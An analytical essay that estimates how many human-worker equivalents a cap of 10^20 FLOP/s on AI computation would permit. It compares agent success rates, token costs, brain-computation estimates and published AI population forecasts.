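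| Work given to agents | Period in 2026 | Success rate | Attempts per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | March | 23% | 4.3 |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | October | 46% | 2.2 |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | March | 13% | 7.7 |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | October | 35% | 2.9 |
| Monitoring training runs | August 1 to October 18 | 79% | 1.3 |
| Writing code that serves models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% | 4.0 |

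Assuming equal spending per attempt, the same company's agents would thus count as three times as many workers when they monitor training runs as when they write serving code. OpenAI cautions that better models may not explain the whole improvement since March, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rates would probably be lower on a random sample of research tasks, because people tend to delegate what they expect an agent to manage.

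Dividing by p assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, an agent that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on 46 percent of tasks and never on the rest. Trying each task once still takes 2.2 attempts per finished task, but retrying the failures uses more computation without finishing any more tasks.

Some failures can be fixed with a little human help. OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Such help saves computation but takes a person's time, and it means that AI did not do the work alone.

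Failures that reviewers miss reduce output more than failures they catch. Suppose agents make 100 attempts with a success rate of 46 percent, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the failures. The reviewer accepts 46 good results and about 11 bad ones, so about one accepted result in five is wrong. If repairing the damage from each bad result takes as much work as two finished tasks, the net gain falls to about 24 tasks, or roughly one for every four attempts instead of one for every two. If each repair takes as much work as four tasks, the net gain is only about 3 tasks.

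An AI review also takes computation. If it uses half as much as the attempt, it raises the computation needed per finished task by 50 percent. The review also has to be accurate. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Any failures that the classifier mistook for successes would have inflated the success rate.

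### A headcount at 10^20 FLOP/s

We can now apply the opening example, a model with 100 billion active parameters, to a day of analyst work. We assume that work taking a person eight hours uses 15 million tokens, with SemiAnalysis' ratio of input to output and 90 percent of the input cached. The agent then writes about 50,000 tokens, reads about 1.5 million new ones, and takes the other 13.5 million from the cache.

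The larger model's weights take 2×10^11 FLOP per token. At an average context length of 64,000 tokens, attention in Kimi K2.6 takes twice as much computation as the weights for each new input token and eight times as much for each output token. If the same proportions hold for the larger model, it needs 6×10^11 FLOP for each new input token and 1.8×10^12 for each output token.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
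|---|---|---|
| Reading new input | 1.5 million × 6×10^11 | 9×10^17 FLOP |
| Writing output | 50,000 × 1.8×10^12 | 9×10^16 FLOP |
| One attempt at a workday's task | sum of the two | about 10^18 FLOP |
| One finished workday, at 46% success | 10^18 / 0.46 | 2.2×10^18 FLOP |
| Computation under the cap in 24 hours | 10^20 × 86,400 | 8.6×10^24 FLOP |
| Worker-equivalents | 8.6×10^24 / 2.2×10^18 | about 4 million |

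The cap allows about 4 million worker-equivalents if the law counts operations performed, or 400,000 if it counts the chips' nominal speed and they achieve 10 percent of it. Both figures already account for AI working around the clock.

Counting by thinking speed gives the same model 150 million eight-hour days of thought each day, nearly 40 times the count by finished work. The computation needed for the work, most of it spent on reading, accounts for a factor of 17, and failed attempts account for the remaining factor of 2.2. The 46 percent success rate comes from research tasks of two to four hours, so it may be too low for routine analysis and too high for a task that takes a full day.

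The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Worker-equivalents at full utilization |
|---|---|
| None | 4 million |
| 7 million tokens per workday | 8.6 million |
| 30 million tokens per workday | 2 million |
| 1.3 billion tokens per workday | 46,000 |
| 95 percent of input cached | 7.4 million |
| No caching | 440,000 |
| 79 percent success | 6.9 million |
| 25 percent success | 2.2 million |

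Caching usually gets too little attention in such estimates. Treating all 15 million tokens as new would reduce the headcount ninefold, and raising the cached share from 90 to 95 percent would nearly double it. An operator under a cap would have a strong reason to keep caches longer, since storing them uses memory but no FLOP/s.

### Research takes much more computation

The analyst figures may be far too low for AI research, which is the work that matters most if the worry is AI speeding up its own development. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but notes that running time does not measure quality.

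OpenAI hasn't reported how many human hours of work this spending replaces, but a survey in the same report allows a rough estimate. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents. On a team of ten, six people with agents would then match ten without, so each person's agents do about two-thirds of a researcher's work. At $2,400 per person, replacing one researcher for a day costs about $3,600.

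At SemiAnalysis' $0.99 per million tokens, $3,600 buys 3.6 billion tokens, 240 times the analyst figure. The example model could then supply only about 36,000 research worker-equivalents under the cap. This figure needs no correction for failures, because the respondents took failures into account when valuing the agents. OpenAI's newest models may cost more per token, so the same money would buy fewer tokens, but a higher price often reflects more computation per token.

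A hypothetical survey question is weak evidence. People may also use agents for marginal work only because their employer pays. If so, the useful part would need much less computation. But the estimate shows that an average token count from office work could overstate an AI research workforce by a factor of a hundred.

The figures are also changing quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* tracks the value of OpenAI researchers' agent use at list prices. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Finished work is unlikely to have grown as fast, so the number of tokens used for each finished hour of research has probably increased.

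Research also uses computation that token counts don't include. In its July note, METR describes agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each agent had continuous access to four H100 servers to test its ideas, and these experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs.

Under Aguirre's definition, experiments that influence an agent's answer would count toward the cap. Four servers normally hold 32 H100s, with a combined nominal speed of about 3.2×10^16 FLOP/s. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would cover only about 3,100 agents each using that much hardware. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, and many kinds of research need fewer experiments, so 3,100 is closer to a low estimate than a typical one.

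In the contest, more spending also didn't buy proportionally more work. METR roughly estimates that a 1 percent improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs about $2,400 to $2,500 in labor. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, but across the models METR tested, people became the better value at budgets between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements.

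METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found them, running it again mostly turns up the same ones. Four million worker-equivalents could therefore do four million separate analyst jobs, but on a single problem they wouldn't make four million times as much progress as one agent.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The main limit of this method is that it applies only to tasks the AI can do. As the success rate approaches zero, the computation needed per finished task grows without bound, until the cap doesn't allow even one worker. The token figures come from tasks that agents finish at least sometimes, so they describe the part of human work where AI is already useful.

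The part of the work that AI can complete is growing, and its limits are hard to determine. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. But it judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR thought it unlikely that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

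Most jobs mix tasks that AI can do with tasks that it can't. Suppose agents can do 80 percent of the work in a job and people must do the rest. The 4 million worker-equivalents could then do their share of 5 million such jobs, but a million people would have to work full time on the remainder. Without those people, the agents would complete none of the jobs, however much computation the cap allowed.

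## Counting by comparison with the human brain

Counting finished work leaves out every task that AI can't yet do. Comparing AI with the human brain avoids this problem. The analyst estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do anything a human brain can do, then divides the cap by that number. This method needs no token counts, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* points out that an analyst who counts basic operations doesn't have to decide where one AI individual ends and another begins.

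The standard reference for estimating the brain's computing power is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. At that rate, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow 100,000 human equivalents.

An amount of compute that is enough to do what the brain does may be more than is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. The builder can count the old bridge's bricks to find a number that is sufficient, but a better design might use fewer. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that commissioned the work, Carlsmith adds that the true minimum could be lower than every estimate in the report. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for one person's thinking, the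 cap allows the thinking of at least 100,000 people, and perhaps far more.

### Synapses and spikes

Carlsmith puts the most weight on the "mechanistic method", which adds up the signals that the brain's neurons send one another. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike. The spike travels to the neuron's synapses, its connections with other neurons, and makes each receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire.

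**FLOP/s for synapses = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike**

The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. In the simplest model, each of these spikes adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover complications such as the way the signal rises and fades. Matching one brain would therefore take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and the cap would allow between 1,000 and 10 million human-speed AI workers.

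The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes per second, mainly because higher rates would take too much energy. According to one study that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. If the average were still 10 spikes per second, the top of the range would rise to 10^18 FLOP/s and the cap would allow only 100 people.

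A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. Simple formulas for this take about 100 FLOP/s per neuron and detailed ones about a million, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Learning adds more computation, because experience changes the strength of synapses. Neuroscientists have no agreed model of this process. Several of the experts thought learning would roughly double the computation, though one richer model of the synapse might multiply it by as much as 30. Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread slowly between cells, to add little.

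Carlsmith also guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough for synapses. At that precision, a cap on nominal 16-bit speed would allow about 200,000 human-speed AI workers at the central estimate, instead of 100,000.

### Vision and communication

The "functional method" estimates the compute needed to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1 million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its actual output need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.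 Across both sets of estimates, the cap would allow anywhere from one to 100 million human-speed AI workers.

Carlsmith tried the same approach with image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognize around ten images per second, and the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. To extend this to the whole brain, Carlsmith assumed that the task occupies 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity and that fully human performance would take 100 times more computation. The result is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith describes the inputs as "very made-up".

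The brain can also be compared with computers by communication bandwidth, the rate at which a system moves data. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, estimated that an Nvidia V100 chip moves data at least ten times as fast as the brain does. If the brain compares no better with the V100 on computing speed than on bandwidth, matching it takes at most the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research group, measured the ratio of communication to computation in eight supercomputers and applied it to the brain, which gave 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either calculation closely. At the cap, 10^14 FLOP/s per person allows a million people, and the AI Impacts range allows between 300 and 10,000.

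### Energy limits

The remaining method uses Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the minimum heat a device must release when it erases one bit of information. At body temperature, this is about 3×10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7×10^21 bits per second.

An efficient digital circuit erases about 128 bits when it multiplies two 4-bit numbers. If the brain did arithmetic the same way, its 20 watts would be enough for at most 5×10^19 multiplications per second, and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would have room for two people. With 8-bit numbers, the limit is about 10^19 per second, which leaves room for ten. Carlsmith also reports an argument from ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The brain uses at most about 2×10^20 of these molecules per second, and Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten to do the useful work of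 one FLOP. That limits the brain to 2×10^19 FLOP/s, so the cap would have room for five people.

One forum post also gives 5×10^19, by dividing a published limit of 2×10^22 logical operations per second by the 409 operations it takes to add two 32-bit numbers. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the published limit is based on less than half as much heat per erased bit as Carlsmith assumes. Starting from 7×10^21 instead would give 1.7×10^19, or about six people.

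All these figures are upper bounds, because a brain can use 20 watts while doing far less computation than physics allows. A single spike in the cortex releases at least 10 billion times the minimum heat for erasing a bit, even though it carries roughly one bit. Around 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep instead of signaling. By the same reasoning, the 300 watts a V100 chip draws would be enough for about 5×10^19 multiplications of 16-bit numbers per second. The chip performs about 10^14, so the method overestimates its speed by a factor of 500,000.

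The ceiling isn't certain either, because a computer can in principle avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to run each step backward. Landauer's principle would not limit how much such a machine could compute. Most of the experts who discussed this with Carlsmith doubted that the brain works this way, since it is warm, noisy and built from large parts.

An upper limit on the computation one brain needs gives only a lower limit on the headcount. If no brain needs more than 5×10^19 FLOP/s, the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is enough for *at least* two brains, and the number could be 100,000 or 10 million. Citing the energy limit to show that 10^20 FLOP/s is a small amount of computation gets the inequality backward.

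In a comment on a forecasting question, Aguirre argued from energy use that it would be surprising if evolution had not brought neurons within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. At one percent of the limit, a brain would perform 7×10^19 erasures per second, so if each erasure counted as one operation, the cap would allow about one brain. Nothing in his proposal suggests that he chose the cap for this reason. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that neurons spend much of their energy moving signals along their fibers, which doesn't require erasing bits.

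### Byrnes's case for a lower figure

Byrnes considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. This assumes that researchers know how to build one and have spent a few years making it efficient. The cap would then allow at least a million such AIs.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's arithmetic but prefers the low end of each input. On this view 10^14 is the better synapse count, because higher counts come from assuming that every neuron has as many connections as the large cells of the cortex. Byrnes also thinks that 0.1 spikes per second is closer to the truth than 1, and that one FLOP per spike is more than enough. In one model that Byrnes finds plausible, the branches of a neuron that receive signals mostly perform logical ANDs and ORs, which are simpler than an addition.

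The broader argument is that simulating a machine takes much more computation than doing its job. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them would take many thousands. Software that used the brain's methods directly should have a similar advantage over a simulation of neurons. Byrnes guesses that this would cut the computation by a factor of perhaps 100, but offers no calculation to support the guess.

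Imitations of old game consoles give a sense of how much the computing speed needed depends on the level of detail. The Super Nintendo, released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Imperfect imitations ran its games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so on a PC running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the console's speed.

Critics of the estimate object that AI chips are poorly suited to brain-like networks, in which only a few scattered connections are active at a time, so a chip would waste most of its arithmetic on zeros. One critic puts the real requirement at 10^17 FLOP/s. The same critic also calculates that fetching the synapses from memory would take about 100 RTX 4090 gaming cards per brain. If the law counted the cards' nominal speed, each brain would use 3.3×10^16 FLOP/s of the cap, and the headcount would fall from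 a million to 3,000. Byrnes replies that the brain probably stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests, perhaps 10 to 100 gigabytes, so a program could use a compressed version.

The other objection is largely about how much computation learning takes. Another researcher Carlsmith interviewed estimates 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, because the chemistry that changes a synapse's strength is complicated and fast. With 10^14 synapses, a brain would need 10^17 FLOP/s, so the cap would allow the equivalent of 1,000 people. But this researcher's estimate would be much lower for a brain that only used what it already knew.

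### The range of headcounts

The table converts the main estimates. It assumes that every permitted operation does useful work.

| Basis for the estimate | FLOP/s per brain | People at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 | 100,000 to 100 million |
| Synapses and spikes, low end | 10^13 | 10 million |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | 1 million |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 100,000 |
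| Supercomputer communication | 10^16 to 3×10^17 | 300 to 10,000 |
| Synapses and spikes, high end | 10^17 | 1,000 |
| Retina, neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | 1 to 10,000 |
| Energy ceiling, 4-bit multiplication | 5×10^19 | 2 |

Like the earlier counts of thinkers, these are counts of minds running at the same time. A cap on nominal speed would lower the counts in proportion to utilization.

Carlsmith gives a probability of less than 10 percent that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. If it does, a system at the cap could run one mind at less than a tenth of human speed. An estimate near 10^21 can be derived from a 2020 study in which it took a large neural network to closely imitate a single cortical neuron. Running a network of that size for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight, since a smaller network might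 do as well.

Newer estimates can also be high because they model more than the task requires. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates that its design for a brain-like computer would need between 8.6×10^16 and 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s to model a human brain, and a second calculation gives 6.24×10^18. The cap would allow between 16 and about 1,200 such brains. But the lower two figures assume that all 86 billion neurons need updating 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, the fastest a neuron can fire. This is at least a thousand times the average rate Carlsmith uses. The paper also counts operations on 64-bit numbers.

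Aguirre's 2023 range for human-speed AI also starts at 10^15, but only because of the mistake in units, so it does not support the central figure.

### A test against present AI systems

Leading language models use roughly 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token. At 10 tokens per second, they use 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 100 to 1,000 times less than Carlsmith's central figure. Yet these models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. In 2020, Carlsmith used three tasks to illustrate what a brain can do. Two of them were solving a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Code and competition mathematics are now among AI's strongest areas.

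Comparing finished work instead of thinking speed narrows the gap. The next table shows the computation for one eight-hour human workday. Its last three rows use the earlier example of a model with 100 billion active parameters.

| What does the work | FLOP per workday |
|---|---|
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9×10^19 |
| Brain at 10^14 FLOP/s | 2.9×10^18 |
| Model thinking at 10 tokens per second | 5.8×10^16 |
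| Model finishing a day of analyst work | 2.2×10^18 |
| Model finishing a day of AI research | 2.4×10^20 |

The model uses about a thirteenth as much computation as a brain for a day of analyst work if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation is right, and nearly the same amount if Byrnes's is. For a day of AI research, it uses about eight times as much as the brain by Carlsmith's estimate. The research number comes from a hypothetical survey question and an assumed price per token, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, it is a reason not to conclude from thinking speed alone that AI does the brain's work with a thousandth of the computation.

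### Where the gap comes from

One explanation for the gap in thinking speed is that brain estimates overstate the compute that cognitive work needs. Evolution was limited to slow, unreliable parts, a brain that fits inside a skull and a design that fits in a small genome. Carlsmith notes that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Counting parts can also produce an estimate that is far too high. A V100 has about 2×10^10 transistors, each of which can switch about a billion times per second. Counting every switch as a FLOP would put the chip's speed at 2×10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times its real speed.

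Byrnes compares the brain directly with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. With 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 needs about 3.5×10^11 FLOP to process a token. Learning from the token as well would triple that to about 10^12, because training takes six FLOP per parameter instead of two. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and related concepts, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses about 3×10^12 FLOP per thought even at 10^14 FLOP/s. GPT-3 would then be about nine times as efficient as the brain without learning and three times as efficient with it, provided that one of its tokens accomplishes about as much as one human thought, which nobody has a good way to check.

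The other explanation is that models do only part of what a brain does. A person learns continuously, makes sense of a changing scene and controls a body. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it can keep notes on a task but doesn't gain a lasting new skill. If these abilities account for most of the brain's computation, an AI that could replace a whole person might need 10^15 FLOP/s after all.

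With present methods, adding these abilities would probably close only part of the gap. If the example model learned from every token it processed, it would need three times as much computation, or 6×10^12 FLOP/s instead of 2×10^12. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates objects in a picture, uses 3×10^11 FLOP per image, or 3×10^12 FLOP/s at ten images per second. Together, learning and vision would bring the total to about 9×10^12 FLOP/s, about a hundredth of Carlsmith's figure. But people learn from far fewer examples than these networks need, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to match that.

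The missing abilities may not matter much for a rule meant to prevent a dangerous group of AIs. For example, AIs don't need balance or a sense of smell to write malicious software. Even if fully replacing a person takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the cap could allow millions of narrower workers, in which case the figure of 100,000 would make the cap look stricter than it is.

An AI that learned an unfamiliar job over several weeks and kept the skill while running on about 10^13 FLOP/s would be strong evidence that the brain estimates are too high, as would a robot that coped with unfamiliar homes using similar compute. It would count against this conclusion if such abilities appeared only in systems that used around 10^15 FLOP/s and disappeared whenever developers tried to make those systems smaller.

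If the computation AI uses to complete a day's research falls from 2.4×10^20 FLOP to well below the brain's 2.9×10^19 as models improve, then research does not need as much computation as the brain uses. If it stays above the brain's level after years of effort to reduce it, 10^15 FLOP/s will look like a reasonable estimate of what a researcher requires, or even a low one.

Neuroscience could settle part of the question independently. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists mapped their connections in 1986, but as of 2020 Carlsmith knew of no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. If one FLOP per spike proved enough to reproduce the worm's behavior, including its learning, Byrnes's figure would become more plausible. If each neuron needed a large network of its own, the estimates near 10^21 would deserve more weight.

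## Published headcounts restated for 10^20 FLOP/s

Published estimates of AI populations run from tens of thousands or fewer to 3 trillion, largely because the amounts of computing they assume are so different. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post from late 2024, attributes the highest figure to a 2023 report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. In one of Davidson's examples, an AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can) runs on 10^16 FLOP/s, and developers use 10^36 FLOP in one year to run AGIs, which is enough for 3 trillion. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow 10,000 of these AGIs.

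The same conversion works for any estimate that includes the computing behind it:

**Headcount at the cap = published headcount × 10^20 / FLOP/s behind the published headcount**

The result applies to a cap on operations performed if that last number counts operations performed, and to a cap on nominal speed if it is calculated from a chip count.

### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of seven million workers for OpenAI needs little adjustment, because the company's inference fleet performed about 1.2×10^20 FLOP/s. That is about 1.7×10^13 FLOP/s per worker, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow about 6 million. The fleet's nominal 16-bit speed was 4.8×10^20 FLOP/s, so the same cap on nominal speed would allow about 1.5 million.

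Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. First, it divided 10^25 FLOP per day by 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gave roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Second, it multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for API customers, which gave 20 trillion. The combined median was 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then divided its token count by the number of tokens in a human workday, which it also estimated in two ways. At human thinking speed, 19 trillion tokens are equivalent to 80 million people. At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's software tasks, they are equivalent to 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined these results into a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

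The median is much closer to the task-based figure. It implies 2.7 million tokens per workday, which is near the middle of the task-based range and 11 times as many as Epoch AI assumes a person thinks. The midpoint between the two figures on a logarithmic scale would have been about 25 million workers.

The median also implies about 530 billion FLOP per token, near the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. The figure is probably this high because the message count covers only text the model generates, while the fleet also processes input and runs other models. Using only the compute-based token estimate, with its middle value of about 40 trillion tokens a day, would roughly double the headcount.

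The interval, scaled to the cap, runs from 350,000 to 260 million. It is wider than necessary because it includes uncertainty about how many chips OpenAI had and how well it used them, which a cap on operations performed would remove.

Epoch AI also compares its estimate of 7 million workers with the brain-based method, which gives about 100,000 for the same fleet. It mistakenly describes the brain-based figure as around 500 times smaller, when it is 70 times smaller. The gap falls to about 20 times when both are counted in eight-hour workdays, because the 7 million includes the factor of three for working around the clock and the brain-based count does not. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 10^25 FLOP per day is enough for about 350,000 such workdays.

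### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's April 2025 compute forecast covers AI researchers running in 2027, so it can't yet be compared with the outcome. Dean expected the leading AI company to devote about 400,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of that year to running 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model. Each copy would produce 230 tokens per second, or about 20 times human thinking speed, for a total of 6 million human-speed thinkers.

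Those chips have a nominal 16-bit speed of 4×10^20 FLOP/s, four times the cap. Scaling the headcount by chip speed therefore gives 75,000 copies, or 1.5 million human-speed thinkers, under the cap.

Counting operations gives a lower number. A model with 10 trillion active parameters needs 2×10^13 FLOP per token, so 10^20 FLOP/s would produce 5 million tokens per second. That is enough for about 22,000 copies at Dean's speed, or 430,000 human-speed thinkers.

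A cap on operations performed usually allows more workers than a cap on nominal speed. Here it allows fewer, because Dean assumes 4-bit arithmetic while the hardware conversion uses the chips' 16-bit speed.

Dean calculates speed from memory bandwidth, assuming that it is the bottleneck, but arithmetic would probably have limited the copies' speed first. The 300,000 copies would need 1.4×10^21 FLOP/s, which is 86 percent of the chips' nominal speed at 4 bits. In Epoch AI's fit to real benchmark runs, chips reach about 65 percent of their nominal speed when arithmetic is the limit.

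The next table repeats both conversions for each quarter, using the 11.5 tokens per second that Dean's figures imply for a person.

| Quarter of 2027 | Parameters | Copies and speed | Share of 4-bit speed needed | Thinkers at the cap, by hardware | Thinkers at the cap, by operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 trillion | 300,000 at 230 tokens/s | 86% | 1.5 million | 430,000 |
| Second | 10 trillion | 400,000 at 290 tokens/s | 97% | 1.7 million | 430,000 |
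| Third | 5 trillion | 500,000 at 360 tokens/s | 56% | 2 million | 870,000 |
| Fourth | 2 trillion | 600,000 at 430 tokens/s | 26% | 2.2 million | 2.2 million |

Dean's summary doesn't match the last row. The summary gives 1 million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, which is equivalent to 50 million human-speed thinkers. The row's 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second are equivalent to about 22 million. At the cap, the summary's figures would allow 5 million human-speed thinkers instead of 2.2 million.

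Dean also shows that running copies faster reduces their total output. Hardware with a nominal 16-bit speed of 10^20 FLOP/s could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each, which would produce 93 percent less in total.

The forecast's compute assumptions have held up well. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. Dean's growth rate of 2.25x a year now looks somewhat low, because Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. For the leading company, Dean assumed an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.74 million over that year, which is consistent with that average.

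Dean's assumption about model size looks much worse. He scaled up from GPT-4, expecting about 1,000 times more training compute. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, and GPT-4 had the reported 280 billion active parameters, the larger model would have about 9 trillion. But Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 has at most 300 billion, and Kimi K3 has 104 billion. Developers may have far larger models that they have not described. If the models of early 2027 have 300 billion active parameters, the cap would allow about 14 million human-speed thinkers by operations, 33 times as many as Dean's figures imply.

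Dean's chips are also hypothetical. They have twice as much memory bandwidth per FLOP/s as an H100, while Nvidia's GB200 racks have slightly less than an H100. With GB200 racks, the lower memory bandwidth alone would cut the hardware-based counts by more than half.

### Estimates based on prices

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted the equivalent of 100 million AI researchers. The calculation assumes tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027, each costing $1 an hour. GPT-4 Turbo cost about $0.03 per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. At that rate, the whole fleet could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 6,000 tokens an hour, that equals the output of about 170 million people, which Aschenbrenner rounds to 200 million and halves to leave chips for experiments.

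At that price, a trillion tokens an hour takes 30 million A100s, whose combined nominal speed is 94 times the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. The cap would therefore allow about 1.8 million human-speed thinkers, or 900,000 if half the computing went to experiments.

The price-based method assigns a lot of compute to each thinker. It implies that an A100 writes only 9 tokens per second, which uses less than 2 percent of the chip's nominal speed at GPT-4's corrected 560 billion FLOP per token. The price of a token also covers idle chips, input processing and profit. If we count only the operations needed to write at Aschenbrenner's human rate, the cap would allow more than 100 million copies of GPT-4.

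Aschenbrenner's hardware forecast is on course. If OpenAI reaches 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, it will have the equivalent of about 22 million A100s. Aschenbrenner also assumed that the price per token of the best models would stay roughly constant. This was a reasonable guess, since GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7. The price of a *fixed* level of performance has fallen much faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

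In *Compute as People*, Milkweed uses prices to count workers by finished work instead of by thought. In METR's study, about $80 of AI use did work that would take a person 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of human labor. Milkweed puts this at about half the hourly cost of an H100 on Amazon's cloud, so half an H100 can do the work of one expert on tasks that models can already complete. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 would amount to 8 million workers, equal to less than 1 percent of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers.

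The cap allows about 100,000 H100s, which could do the work of 200,000 people at any moment. Running around the clock, they would do as much work each day as 600,000 people working eight-hour days.

This result depends heavily on the rental price. Milkweed's figures imply about $12 an hour for an H100, while Aschenbrenner's $1 for an A100 scales to about $3. At $3, the same $6 pays for two H100s, and the cap allows only 50,000 workers at a time. Better caching would allow more. Milkweed cites a test in which agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 in each eight-hour run, at a cost of $123 per run. The testers noted that caching could have made the runs much cheaper.

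Milkweed predicted that if inference costs kept falling at least tenfold a year, the world would have enough computing for all its knowledge workers by 2027. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen that fast. If the whole decline came from models using fewer operations, Milkweed's 200,000 workers at the cap would become 20 million after two years. But cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce prices, and neither would raise the number of workers under a cap.

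### The forum calculation of AGI populations

*Counting AGIs* also describes an earlier calculation by Davidson about GPT-4. Davidson assumed that OpenAI could reuse its training hardware for inference, which gave 3×10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token and a human speed of 10 tokens per second, this was enough to run 300,000 copies. The 10^20 FLOP/s cap would allow 10 million.

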